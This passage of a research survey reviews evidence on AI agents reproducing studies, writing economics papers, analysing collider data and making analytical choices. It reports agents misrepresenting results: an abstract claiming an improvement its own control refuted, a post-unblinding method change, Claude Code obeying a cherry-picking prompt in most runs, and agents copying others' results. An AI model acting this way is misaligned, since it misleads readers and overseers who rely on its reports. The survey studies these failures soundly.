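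Opus 4.7 also reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time. But the original authors had reported support for these claims, so an agent that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The effect sizes are better evidence, though they are also partly a test of replication, because for some studies the only available data came from a later replication.

The figure stayed at 24% when the agent didn't have the methods section, and was 22% when it had only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent picks a plausible analysis from the claim and the data, and that further detail changes little. If so, clearer methods sections, which Kohler and colleagues see as the main need, would help only agents that follow them closely.

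For 82 of the studies, human analysts had already reanalysed the same claims. Opus 4.7's effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original in 40% of these studies, compared with 28% for the human analysts, and its conclusions matched the original in 95%, compared with 83%. This doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was the better analyst, because some original analyses may have been flawed. The human analysts were also free to choose any defensible method, whereas Opus 4.7's task was to test the paper's claim.

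### With new data to find

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a replication benchmark of 19 claims that human teams had already tested on new data. For each claim, an agent has to search the web for suitable data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim held up.

For 12 of the 19 claims, GPT-5, the best of the four models at judging them, found at least one of the data sources that the human team had used. It found all of the sources for only 3 claims. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the right data whether or not they had found it, and with that data GPT-5 scored 96 out of 100 for running the analysis. An agent that had to rely on its own search would have got stuck much earlier, although it might sometimes have found other data that also worked.

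GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 15 of the 19 claims. The paper's table lists 14 claims that met the criteria for replication and 5 that did not, but its text gives these numbers as 4 and 15. GPT-5's detailed scores are possible only with a split of 14 and 5, and they imply that it matched the human verdict on all 5 claims in the smaller group and 10 of the 14 in the larger. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched the human team on 14 claims but on none of the smaller group. GPT-5 agreed less with the human teams when it had to write the code itself.

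Nineteen claims are too few to measure an agent's ability precisely, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. All the claims came from observational studies with data on the web, so the benchmark does not cover the many replications that need a new experiment or survey.

### People and AI on the same studies

The best controlled comparison is an experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to upload the paper, code and data to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, without looking at those files themselves.

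Each team had seven hours to work with a published study, its data and its code. It had to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds when the analysis is done differently. The organisers had already reproduced the results with only minor changes, such as updating file paths.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
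|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT gave the AI-assisted teams no measurable advantage, and they found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in how the code builds the outcome variable. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the gap in reproduction rates. The number of errors found varied widely between teams, and the p-value is 0.049 before adjusting for the event and the teams' skills and 0.006 after. The AI-assisted teams may have found fewer errors because people who hand routine work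 to a chatbot read the code less closely. Every kind of team missed most of the errors that the organisers knew about, 85% on average.

*PNAS* published the article in May 2026, but the events took place between February and November 2024. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through ChatGPT, which could run Python, but the studies' code was in Stata or R. Team members later described made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and material that exceeded the model's memory. The teams also passed files to the chatbot by hand, which is a poor imitation of an agent that can open files directly. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a likely lower bound on what autonomous AI could do.

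### What later agents change

Later agents are better at rerunning a study's code. The AI-led teams of 2024 reproduced 37% of their studies. In 2026, Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench, and Xu and Yang's system fully reproduced 94.4% of the papers whose files it could run. These tests used different papers and criteria, so the gains are approximate, but the change in papers is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Scores on the hardest level of CORE-Bench also rose, from 19% for the best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, to 51% for a later agent using Claude Opus 4.1, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest named in these studies, so current agents probably do better still.

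Checking studies has also become much cheaper and faster. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing one economics study by hand costs about $365. Xu and Yang report that an earlier reanalysis of 67 studies using one statistical method took about four years, while their system processed those and 25 more within days.

There is much less evidence on whether agents can find errors, the task where the human-only teams did best. None of the 2026 studies above measured how many of the authors' mistakes agents caught. An agent can rerun a paper's code successfully without noticing a mistake in it, because the code will reproduce the mistaken result exactly.

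People are using AI to look for errors in published studies. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality feature in debates about taxing wealth. The auditor listed 147 serious problems (53 major defects and 94 major contested choices) and concluded that none overturned a paper's core result, though the headline magnitudes often did not hold up. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a wealth tax. The auditor did not post the underlying code or data, so other researchers would have to redo the work to find out how many of the 147 problems are real.

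## Can AI agents carry out a new study from question to paper?

Unlike a reproduction, a new study has no published answer to check against. By late 2026, agents in just two projects had produced nearly 2,000 papers on new questions. People still chose the field or the goal. The papers fell short of good human work, apparently more in their ideas than in their execution, but the size of the gap is uncertain because other language models did most of the judging.

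### How Project APE produces a paper

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) uses AI agents to write economics papers about the effects of government policies. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it in February 2026 at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, because most policies never get a rigorous evaluation. Its agents have concluded, for example, that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially reduced construction investment.

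A person starts each paper by choosing settings. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) found seven in the project's files, including the policy area, the statistical method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how much risk to take. Claude Code then proposes research questions, which other language models rank. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab*, Claude Code records a timestamped research plan before the analysis. The agent could still have looked at the data before recording the plan.

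Next, Claude Code downloads public data, such as government statistics and surveys. If it can't get the data, it switches to another question, according to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's own description of its methods. Claude Code then writes and runs the analysis in R.

Most APE papers use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose construction spending fell from 100 to 80 in towns with a ban on second homes, and from 100 to 95 in towns without one. The estimated effect is

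(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15

The second bracket removes the fall that would have happened anyway, provided that spending in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. An agent can do the arithmetic easily, but it is difficult to find a policy and a comparison group for which that assumption is believable.

Claude Code then drafts the paper. Other models review its argument, theory, figures and prose, write referee reports and prompt a revision. Further checks scan the code for invented data and test whether it reproduces the results. A paper that fails receives "virtual losses" in a tournament against published papers from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

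### How matches become a ranking

In each match, a language model reads two papers, with no indication of which is AI-generated, and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever paper it reads first. Its instructions are to reward new questions and credible designs, even when a study finds no effect, and to penalise failed checks and shallow analysis.

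The TrueSkill rating system turns the results into a ranking. It gives each paper an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. With TrueSkill's usual settings, a new paper starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.3. When one new paper beats another, the winner's μ rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and σ falls to 7.2 for both. A win over a much stronger paper moves the ratings more than an expected one. Papers are ranked by

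score = μ − 3σ

so a paper needs a consistent record to rank highly. One with μ = 30 and σ = 6 scores 12, while one with μ = 27 and σ = 2 scores 21.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the standings on 13 April 2026, the latest published comparison. The 41 human papers had an average score of 27.8, and the 981 AI papers averaged 12.3. Some of that gap may reflect certainty instead of quality, because a paper's score rises as it plays more matches, even if its μ stays the same. The project also reports Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, which don't have this problem. Human papers averaged 1743 and AI papers 1263. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the higher-rated paper wins is

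1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A gap of 480 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 94%, but the human papers' actual win rate was 82.9% (Li, 2026, *The Ideation Bottleneck*). It is probably lower because ratings vary within each group, so many matches are closer than the averages suggest.

AI papers therefore won at most 17% of their matches against human papers in April, up from 3.5% at launch. The increase may not mean the AI papers got better, because the lab switched the judge from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in between. The human papers are an unusually strong comparison group, since leading journals had accepted all of them.

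### Can a language model judge economics papers?

The judge could be biased in either direction. It might favour text written by a language model, although the lab tried to limit this by choosing a judge from a different company than the writer. It might also favour published papers that were in its training data, since economists often post drafts online long before publication.

A judge that only reads the paper can also miss errors in the analysis. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers from nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Catching such an error requires tracing the number back to the file. In the same study, a second AI judge ranked the groups of agents in the same order as the first but passed twice as many papers. This makes an AI judge's rankings, which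 APE relies on, somewhat more believable than its pass rates.

Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors overlap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, then n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so nine judges are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44.

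Human reviewers are not reliable either. The same review reports that in controlled trials they found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could score well by objecting to every sentence.

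Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, according to *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Economist and the research-checking company Refine also used AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten. The Economist warns that the two checks are not directly comparable, and Refine's human reviewer may have removed false alarms that stayed in the APE count. But even if half of the 842 papers were flagged wrongly, 42% of the APE papers checked would contain a severe error. The project warns people not to use its papers to make policy.

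### Are the ideas or the execution weaker?

Li compared 912 APE papers with 41 human ones and scored ideas and execution separately. A language model isolated each paper's idea by condensing the abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words. This paragraph covered the question, the gap in existing research, the approach and the claimed contribution, but not the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for a top journal. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper and marked its execution out of 5.

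| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (probability of "exceptional") | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution overall | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why the effect occurs | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Quality of the data | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Design for isolating the effect | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
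| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

AI papers matched human papers on robustness checks but were much weaker at explaining why a policy had its effect.

Li attributes 71% of the overall quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The 71% is the idea gap divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps, 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), so it doesn't show why AI papers lost matches. In the tournament, a paper's rank was more closely related to its execution score (correlation 0.40) than to its idea score (0.22), though the same model judged both the execution and the matches.

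Part of the idea gap may also come from how the ideas were scored. The models that scored them were trained on the prestige of the journals where past papers appeared, and every human paper in the comparison came from a prestigious journal. Most of the publication decisions the models were trained on were in management research, not economics.

Only 7 of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of human papers would be expected to do so, since the two scores are almost unrelated. But 64% of AI papers beat the lowest human score on each measure.

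The AI papers were also less varied. Difference-in-differences was the main method in 74% of them, compared with 24% of human papers. Li suggests that relying on this method limits the questions the agents can study, because it suits sudden policy changes and little else. But the settings at launch left the choice of method to a person, so people may have contributed to the pattern.

Another experiment supports Li's view that ideas are the weaker part. Between August and November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a research platform. People supplied the general topic, computing power and budget, but the rules barred them from programming, debugging or writing, according to Infobae's *Eduardo Levy Yeyati* (2026). A Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes how two AI judges compared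 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints. The judges scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Preprints are an easier comparison than papers in leading journals, which may be why the agents did better on rigour here but worse on execution in Li's study.

### Do agents do better on well-studied topics?

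Zampa tested whether APE papers do better in fields that already have many papers. He used a model that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for abstracts on similar topics. He compared each APE paper with 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and found its 100 nearest neighbours. To measure how many close neighbours a paper has, he added up e^((similarity − 1) / 0.1) across the 100 in his main version, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 and one with 0.7 adds 0.05.

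An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 45 more Elo points for AI papers (95% range 7 to 83) and 11 more for human papers (95% range −34 to 56).

Zampa thinks this suggests that agents do better where they can follow patterns from their training data. The judge might instead prefer familiar topics, but then human papers should benefit too, and he found no clear sign that they do. This evidence is weak because there are only 41 human papers and the range for them includes 45 Elo points, the figure for AI papers. The effect is fairly small. A 45-point advantage raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to 56%, and the average gap between human and AI papers is more than ten times as large.

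### Claude Code analyses collider data

Particle physicists can sometimes check an agent's result against a published measurement, rather than relying only on a language model to judge it. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, first posted in March 2026, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code analyse archived collisions from two experiments at the CERN laboratory. ALEPH ran on an earlier collider, and CMS runs on the current one. The main analyses used Claude Opus 4.8.

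The physicists chose what to measure and told the agents where the data were. They also wrote a general guide to how such analyses work, conventions for the field and rules for the agents, much as a research group would train a new student. For the ALEPH data, the agents could search hundreds of the experiment's old papers. The agents planned each analysis themselves, chose which collisions to keep, estimated the background and the uncertainties, and wrote a report. Other AI agents reviewed each stage and could send the work back.

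Physicists usually blind their analyses, which means hiding the important part of the data until they have settled the method, so that they can't adjust it towards the answer they expect. The agents developed their analyses on simulated data and then tested them on a random 10% of the real data. A person had to approve the work before the agents could see the rest.

Eight of the nine results that the team compared with published values agreed to within two standard errors. The exception was the width of the Z boson, a measure of how quickly this particle decays, which was 3.4 standard errors below the published value. Some of the matches were easy to achieve because the uncertainties were large. For the strength of one Higgs boson signal, the agent got 1.20 ± 1.13, while the published value was 1.01 ± 0.41. The combined uncertainty is √(1.13² + 0.41²) = 1.20, so any answer between about −1.4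 and 3.4 would have counted as a match, including zero, which would mean no signal.

This Higgs analysis also shows how blinding can fail. The agent's first result on the full data was 0.34. After the agent replaced a rough assumption about the main background with a direct measurement, the result rose to 1.20, close to the expected value of 1. Moreno and colleagues treat this as the agent correcting its own mistake, and the new method does seem better. However, the agent made the change after seeing the first result, which blinding is meant to prevent.

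To the team's knowledge, one of the measurements had never been made before in collisions of electrons and positrons. It was the Lund jet plane, a map of how sprays of particles split as they form. The idea came from the prompt, which stated that this would be the first such measurement. In an early draft, the agent claimed that the data ruled out existing simulations "at high significance". It withdrew the claim after an AI reviewer traced it to an error in the treatment of uncertainties. The physicists present the result as a candidate for others to verify.

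Each analysis took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. A physics analysis of this kind typically takes years. The physicists examined two analyses closely and did not check the others to the standard of their own publications. They found that the agents often identified a problem correctly in their reports but did not fix it.

### Letting the AI choose the question

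*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) let the agent choose its own research question and reported all five runs in the evaluation. Other projects have shown only their best work. The AI Scientist-v2 team, for instance, chose the most promising outputs to submit to a workshop, and one of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold.

The agent was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, running in Codex. It listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help with, and wrote at least 15 candidate questions. It discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. GPT-6 Astra criticised the five best, then the agent chose one, did the analysis on a laptop and wrote the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 reran the study and reviewed it, and the agent revised the paper. Each first draft took the agent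 between 6.5 and 11.7 hours.

People gave the agent no research advice during the runs, but Fujimura had already written about 7,300 words of instructions and another 2,400 words on how to find a question. In 13 development runs, small changes to the description of the research area coincided with large changes in what the agent chose to study. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent often wrote about caches and document retrieval. After a new version dropped the field and suggested societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about them.

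Even with a broad area to explore, the agent kept returning to similar questions. Four of the five final papers used annual summaries of satellite images to study tree cover, crops or wetlands. Two of the five main results were negative or null. In another paper, revisiting the same places gave better estimates of yearly changes in crop diversity than sampling new ones, but assuming no change worked better still.

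Claude's review caught a serious mistake in the last run. The agent had tested whether the satellite summaries helped match wetlands with similar water conditions. Scrambled summaries, which it tried as a control, produced changes just as large, but the abstract of its draft still presented an improvement as a finding. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any improvement.

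Two more AI models, which saw only the finished papers, gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 on a leading machine-learning conference's scale. They rated most of the papers at the level of a workshop, which is easier to get into, and gave them low marks for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the judge considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

The first of the five runs was a pilot that the original plan excluded. Fujimura added it after seeing the results of three later runs, and cancelled the planned final run. This broke the pre-registered plan but probably didn't inflate the results, because the pilot had the lowest or joint lowest average score from each judge.

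### When experts judge the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton and other institutions, used expert judges, whereas no person graded Fujimura's papers or APE's tournament matches. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the two papers' authors graded the results.

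The authors clearly rejected both AI papers, and a second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. People had supplied the questions, so the agents' choice of topic didn't cause the failures. But two papers are a very small sample. Authors may also judge a rival answer harshly when they have spent months on the question, though they know it well enough to notice mistakes that a reviewer reading the paper for the first time would miss.

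## Can AI's analytical choices be trusted without supervision?

Most of the failures in the earlier sections were mistakes, which a careful reader could in principle find. But two analysts who make no mistakes can still get different answers from the same data, because many analytical choices have more than one defensible option. Human experts often disagree for this reason, and so do AI agents. Agents that run on the same model can also agree only because they share a tendency.

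### How far human experts disagree

The lecturer's slope was 1.5 marks per hour without last year's marks in the regression and 0.6 with them. If half of a group of analysts chose each regression, the two halves would get slopes 0.9 apart, although each analyst would report a standard error of only 0.5. Economists call the spread between analysts' estimates the nonstandard error, and often measure it by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. A larger sample would shrink the standard error, but the two regressions would still give different slopes.

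*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) measured how much results depend on analysts' choices. Twenty-nine teams used the same dataset to test whether soccer referees were biased by players' skin colour. Each team specified its analysis differently, and their estimates ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive.

Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers had recorded every step of each team's work, expecting the teams' choices to explain the differences, but those choices explained very little.

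Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data held two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing, so two teams could be answering different questions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that researchers commonly start with a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell is right that the question was loose, but the choice of measure was among the recorded choices, which together don't account for most of the spread in results.

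The third study had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. The nonstandard errors were about as large as the standard errors. Teams agreed fairly well when the data contained the answer almost directly. The interquartile range of their estimates was 1.2 percentage points a year for the change in the share of trading done for clients, but 21.4 for clients' trading revenue, which takes more steps to calculate.

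### 150 agents and one dataset

The finance study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar study with 150 Claude agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6, for $1,558 in about 25 hours. The agents analysed more than 7 billion rows of data, covering ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's results.

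For each of six quantities, an agent had to choose a measure and estimate the average change per year.

| Quantity | Median change per year | Interquartile range, in points | Most important choice | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
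| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Realised gap between buying and selling prices | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Sixty of the agents counted the shares that changed hands and found a fall of 4.6% a year. The rest counted the dollars and found a rise of 6.1%. Both answers are right. Dollar volume is the number of shares times the price, so the two fit together if the fund's price rose by about 11% a year:

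0.954 × 1.112 = 1.061

The interquartile range of 10.7 points is the gap between the two groups, because the 25th-percentile estimate comes from an agent that counted shares and the 75th-percentile estimate from one that counted dollars. Within each group the range was at most 0.25 points. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader of a single report would have had no hint that an equally competent report gave the opposite result.

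The 95% is the highest of the six figures, and on half of the questions no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variation. Small computational decisions also affected the results. Some agents measured market efficiency by the correlation between one price movement and the next, and found a change of −0.6% a year if they kept the correlation's sign but +1.6% if they dropped it.

### Why review did not help, and copying did

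Two AI reviewers then scored each report and criticised its methods, and Gao and Xiao asked the agents to revise. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure. Yet the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the group's median and 40% moved away.

A reviewer can find a weak argument or a wrong formula, but it is not a mistake to measure volume in either dollars or shares. The question was whether volume had changed, and a reviewer could not tell from the data which measure the questioner meant. Each agent therefore received criticism of its own choice, but the agents had no common reason to settle on one measure.

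In the third round, the agents saw the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. This time the spread shrank by 80% to 99% among agents whose measures converged, which Gao and Xiao attribute to imitation. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used the correlation measure switched to the one in the top reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the first-round split still held before these switches, about 97 agents would end up on shares and 53 on dollars, leaving the group as divided as before even though most agents had switched.

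In the third round of the efficiency analysis, the agents agreed on whom to copy, relying on ratings from the same reviewers whose advice had not brought them any closer together. A person who saw only that round might mistake their agreement for evidence that their result was correct.

### Agreement that comes from the model

Agents can also agree without seeing one another's work. In the first round, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by correlation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, although the question was equally ambiguous. Agreement had a better basis where the question specified the measure, and there both companies' agents estimated that the quoted gap fell by 6.2% a year.

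All 150 Claude agents also estimated the change by fitting a trend line. In the human study, 58% of teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have favoured trend lines.

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 repeat the 164-team study 158 times, using the original finance data and hypotheses. The AI estimates varied less than the human ones on most hypotheses. For the share of trading done for clients, the interquartile range was 0.1 percentage points for the AI and 1.2 for people, and the medians were close (−3.7% a year for the AI and −3.3% for people). On the more complicated hypotheses, the medians were further apart. For clients' trading revenue, the AI median was a rise of 1.0% a year and the human median was zero.

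Many human teams dropped outliers or the first and last minutes of trading, but GPT-5.2 rarely did. Part of the reason may be that it never saw the data. Because of a confidentiality agreement, it could only read a description of the files and write code, which the researchers ran for it, so it had little evidence of outliers. Huang and colleagues count any difference from the human results as an "AI error" but take no position on which side was right, and they point out that some of the human choices were doubtful.

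### Agents against economists

RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes a working paper by Serafin Grundl for the US Federal Reserve that compared AI agents with 146 teams of human researchers. Both groups estimated how full-time work was affected by eligibility for DACA, a US programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation. In the first of three versions of the task, teams designed their own study. The second prescribed the research design, and the third also supplied cleaned data.

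According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the AI agents and the humans had similar median estimates, but the humans produced more extreme ones. Three AI models ranked the submissions in 300 groups of four. All three put Codex with GPT-5.4 first, Codex with GPT-5.3 second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third and the human team last.

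Opus 4.6 was one of the reviewers, and it ranked its own side's work below both Codex versions, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the order. The models could still share a preference for how AI writes up a study. Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on work, so the ranking measures approval rather than accuracy. The similar medians are the firmer finding. For someone who would otherwise rely on one economist's estimate, an agent whose estimate falls near the middle of those from 146 teams, with less risk of an extreme result, could be the safer choice.

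### How a prompt changes the verdict

An agent's conclusion can also change even when its numbers barely change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question from the 73-team study to Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the full analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

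| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis, out of 20 | Codex runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to favour the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

The neutral results are reassuring because the agents supported the hypothesis about as often (10% and 15%) as the teams in the human study (8 of 72, or 11%). Claude Code averaged 53 specifications per run, compared with about 16 per human team. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stated belief changed which specifications the agents ran but had no detectable effect on their average estimates.

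Telling Claude Code to favour the hypothesis raised its support for it from 10% to 90%. In the same runs, the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Its interpretation of the estimates therefore changed much more than the estimates themselves. One run, for example, concluded that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of 18 effects were in the predicted direction.

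Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans defined in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Under the third prompt only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis. But 18 of the 20 runs supported it, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule did too. Writing down a rule evidently gave little protection when the agent chose the rule itself and was told to find support.

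The third prompt is an open request for cherry-picking, so the experiment mostly tests whether agents obey. Claude Code largely did, and Codex did not. Most of the estimates were close to zero, which a supervisor would have seen in the full table, but someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled. Unsupervised use makes such readers more common. An earlier section described agents that copied published numbers after a similar instruction.

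### Running the defensible alternatives

Since agents will not settle on one best specification, Gao and Xiao built a system that tries many of them. It starts from a published paper's data and code and works as follows:

1. One agent reproduces the published result. Nothing else starts until it succeeds.
2. Another lists the choices in the analysis and the options for each, between 138 and 266 options per paper.
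3. A separate agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option has to fit the paper's claim, suit the research design and not duplicate another option. This agent also decides how to test for significance before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. Another agent writes code that runs the combinations.
5. A reviewing agent checks the code and can send it back.
6. Two more agents compare the results with what the paper's authors wrote and assemble a report.

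The system runs roughly 100 to 250 specifications rather than every valid one. It combines the options for the four to eight choices that seem to matter most and sets the rest to sensible defaults.

The lecturer's study might involve three such choices: whether to drop the student who reported 200 hours, whether to use a line or a curve, and whether to include last year's marks. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. Suppose that more study goes with higher marks in all eight, but significantly so only in the four without last year's marks. The direction then holds in 100% of specifications, and the full conclusion, which needs both direction and significance, survives in 50%. If the rating agent decides that a study of the effect of an extra hour must include last year's marks, the four significant specifications drop out and survival falls to zero, although no estimate has changed. The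 survival rate therefore depends heavily on which specifications the agent considers valid.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, without naming them. The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten, then ran 1,755 specifications. The median cost was $56 per paper.

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Specifications that were also significant | What weakened or limited the result |
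|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Effect about half the published size |
| B | 72% | 9% | Test ignored that whole groups were treated together |
| C | 95% | 3% | Same problem as B |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Little |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Outcome recorded only for a selected subset |
| E | 22% | 0% | Comparison group included units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | Little |
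| F, second analysis | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | How the sample was cleaned |
| H | 77% | 0% | Choice of significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | Groups were already on different trends |
| J | 93% | 47% | An "effect" appeared before the treatment |

The effects usually kept their direction but often lost their statistical significance. The problem in papers B and C is common. Suppose the lecturer gives a study course to two of her four classes of 30 students. Students in a class share a teacher and a timetable, so the 120 students provide much less evidence than they would if each had been assigned separately. Paper C calculated its standard errors as if smaller units had received the treatment separately. When the system corrected this, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150.

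Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about the soundness of their results that their own data did not support. In one, the authors wrote that calculating standard errors at the level of the treated groups made no difference, but every main result lost statistical significance when the agents did this. Choices that authors had explained and defended tended to hold up better.

These figures don't estimate how much published research is fragile, because Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample, and a specification can lose significance merely because it uses less data. The survival rate can also overstate how robust a result is. Paper J looks fairly solid at 47%, but 90 of its 91 surviving specifications also found an effect before the treatment had happened.

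### Can AI check AI?

Gao and Xiao report that their reviewing agents found the substantive errors before people did. The reviewers logged 5 errors serious enough to block a result and 41 other major ones. One agent had mislabelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which should find no effect where none exists, but had let the real effect leak into it. Both errors would have produced believable numbers.

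This is good evidence that a second agent is worth having, but only weak evidence that it can replace a person. People reviewed each paper's set-up before the run and the final report after it, while the AI reviewers checked the code in between, so the AI reviewers had the first chance to catch errors in the code. Gao and Xiao did not have an expert check the same code independently, so nobody knows how many of the 46 errors a person would have caught, or how many errors both would have missed. A fairer trial would plant known errors in the code, give it separately to agents and to experts, and count false alarms as well as the errors each group found.

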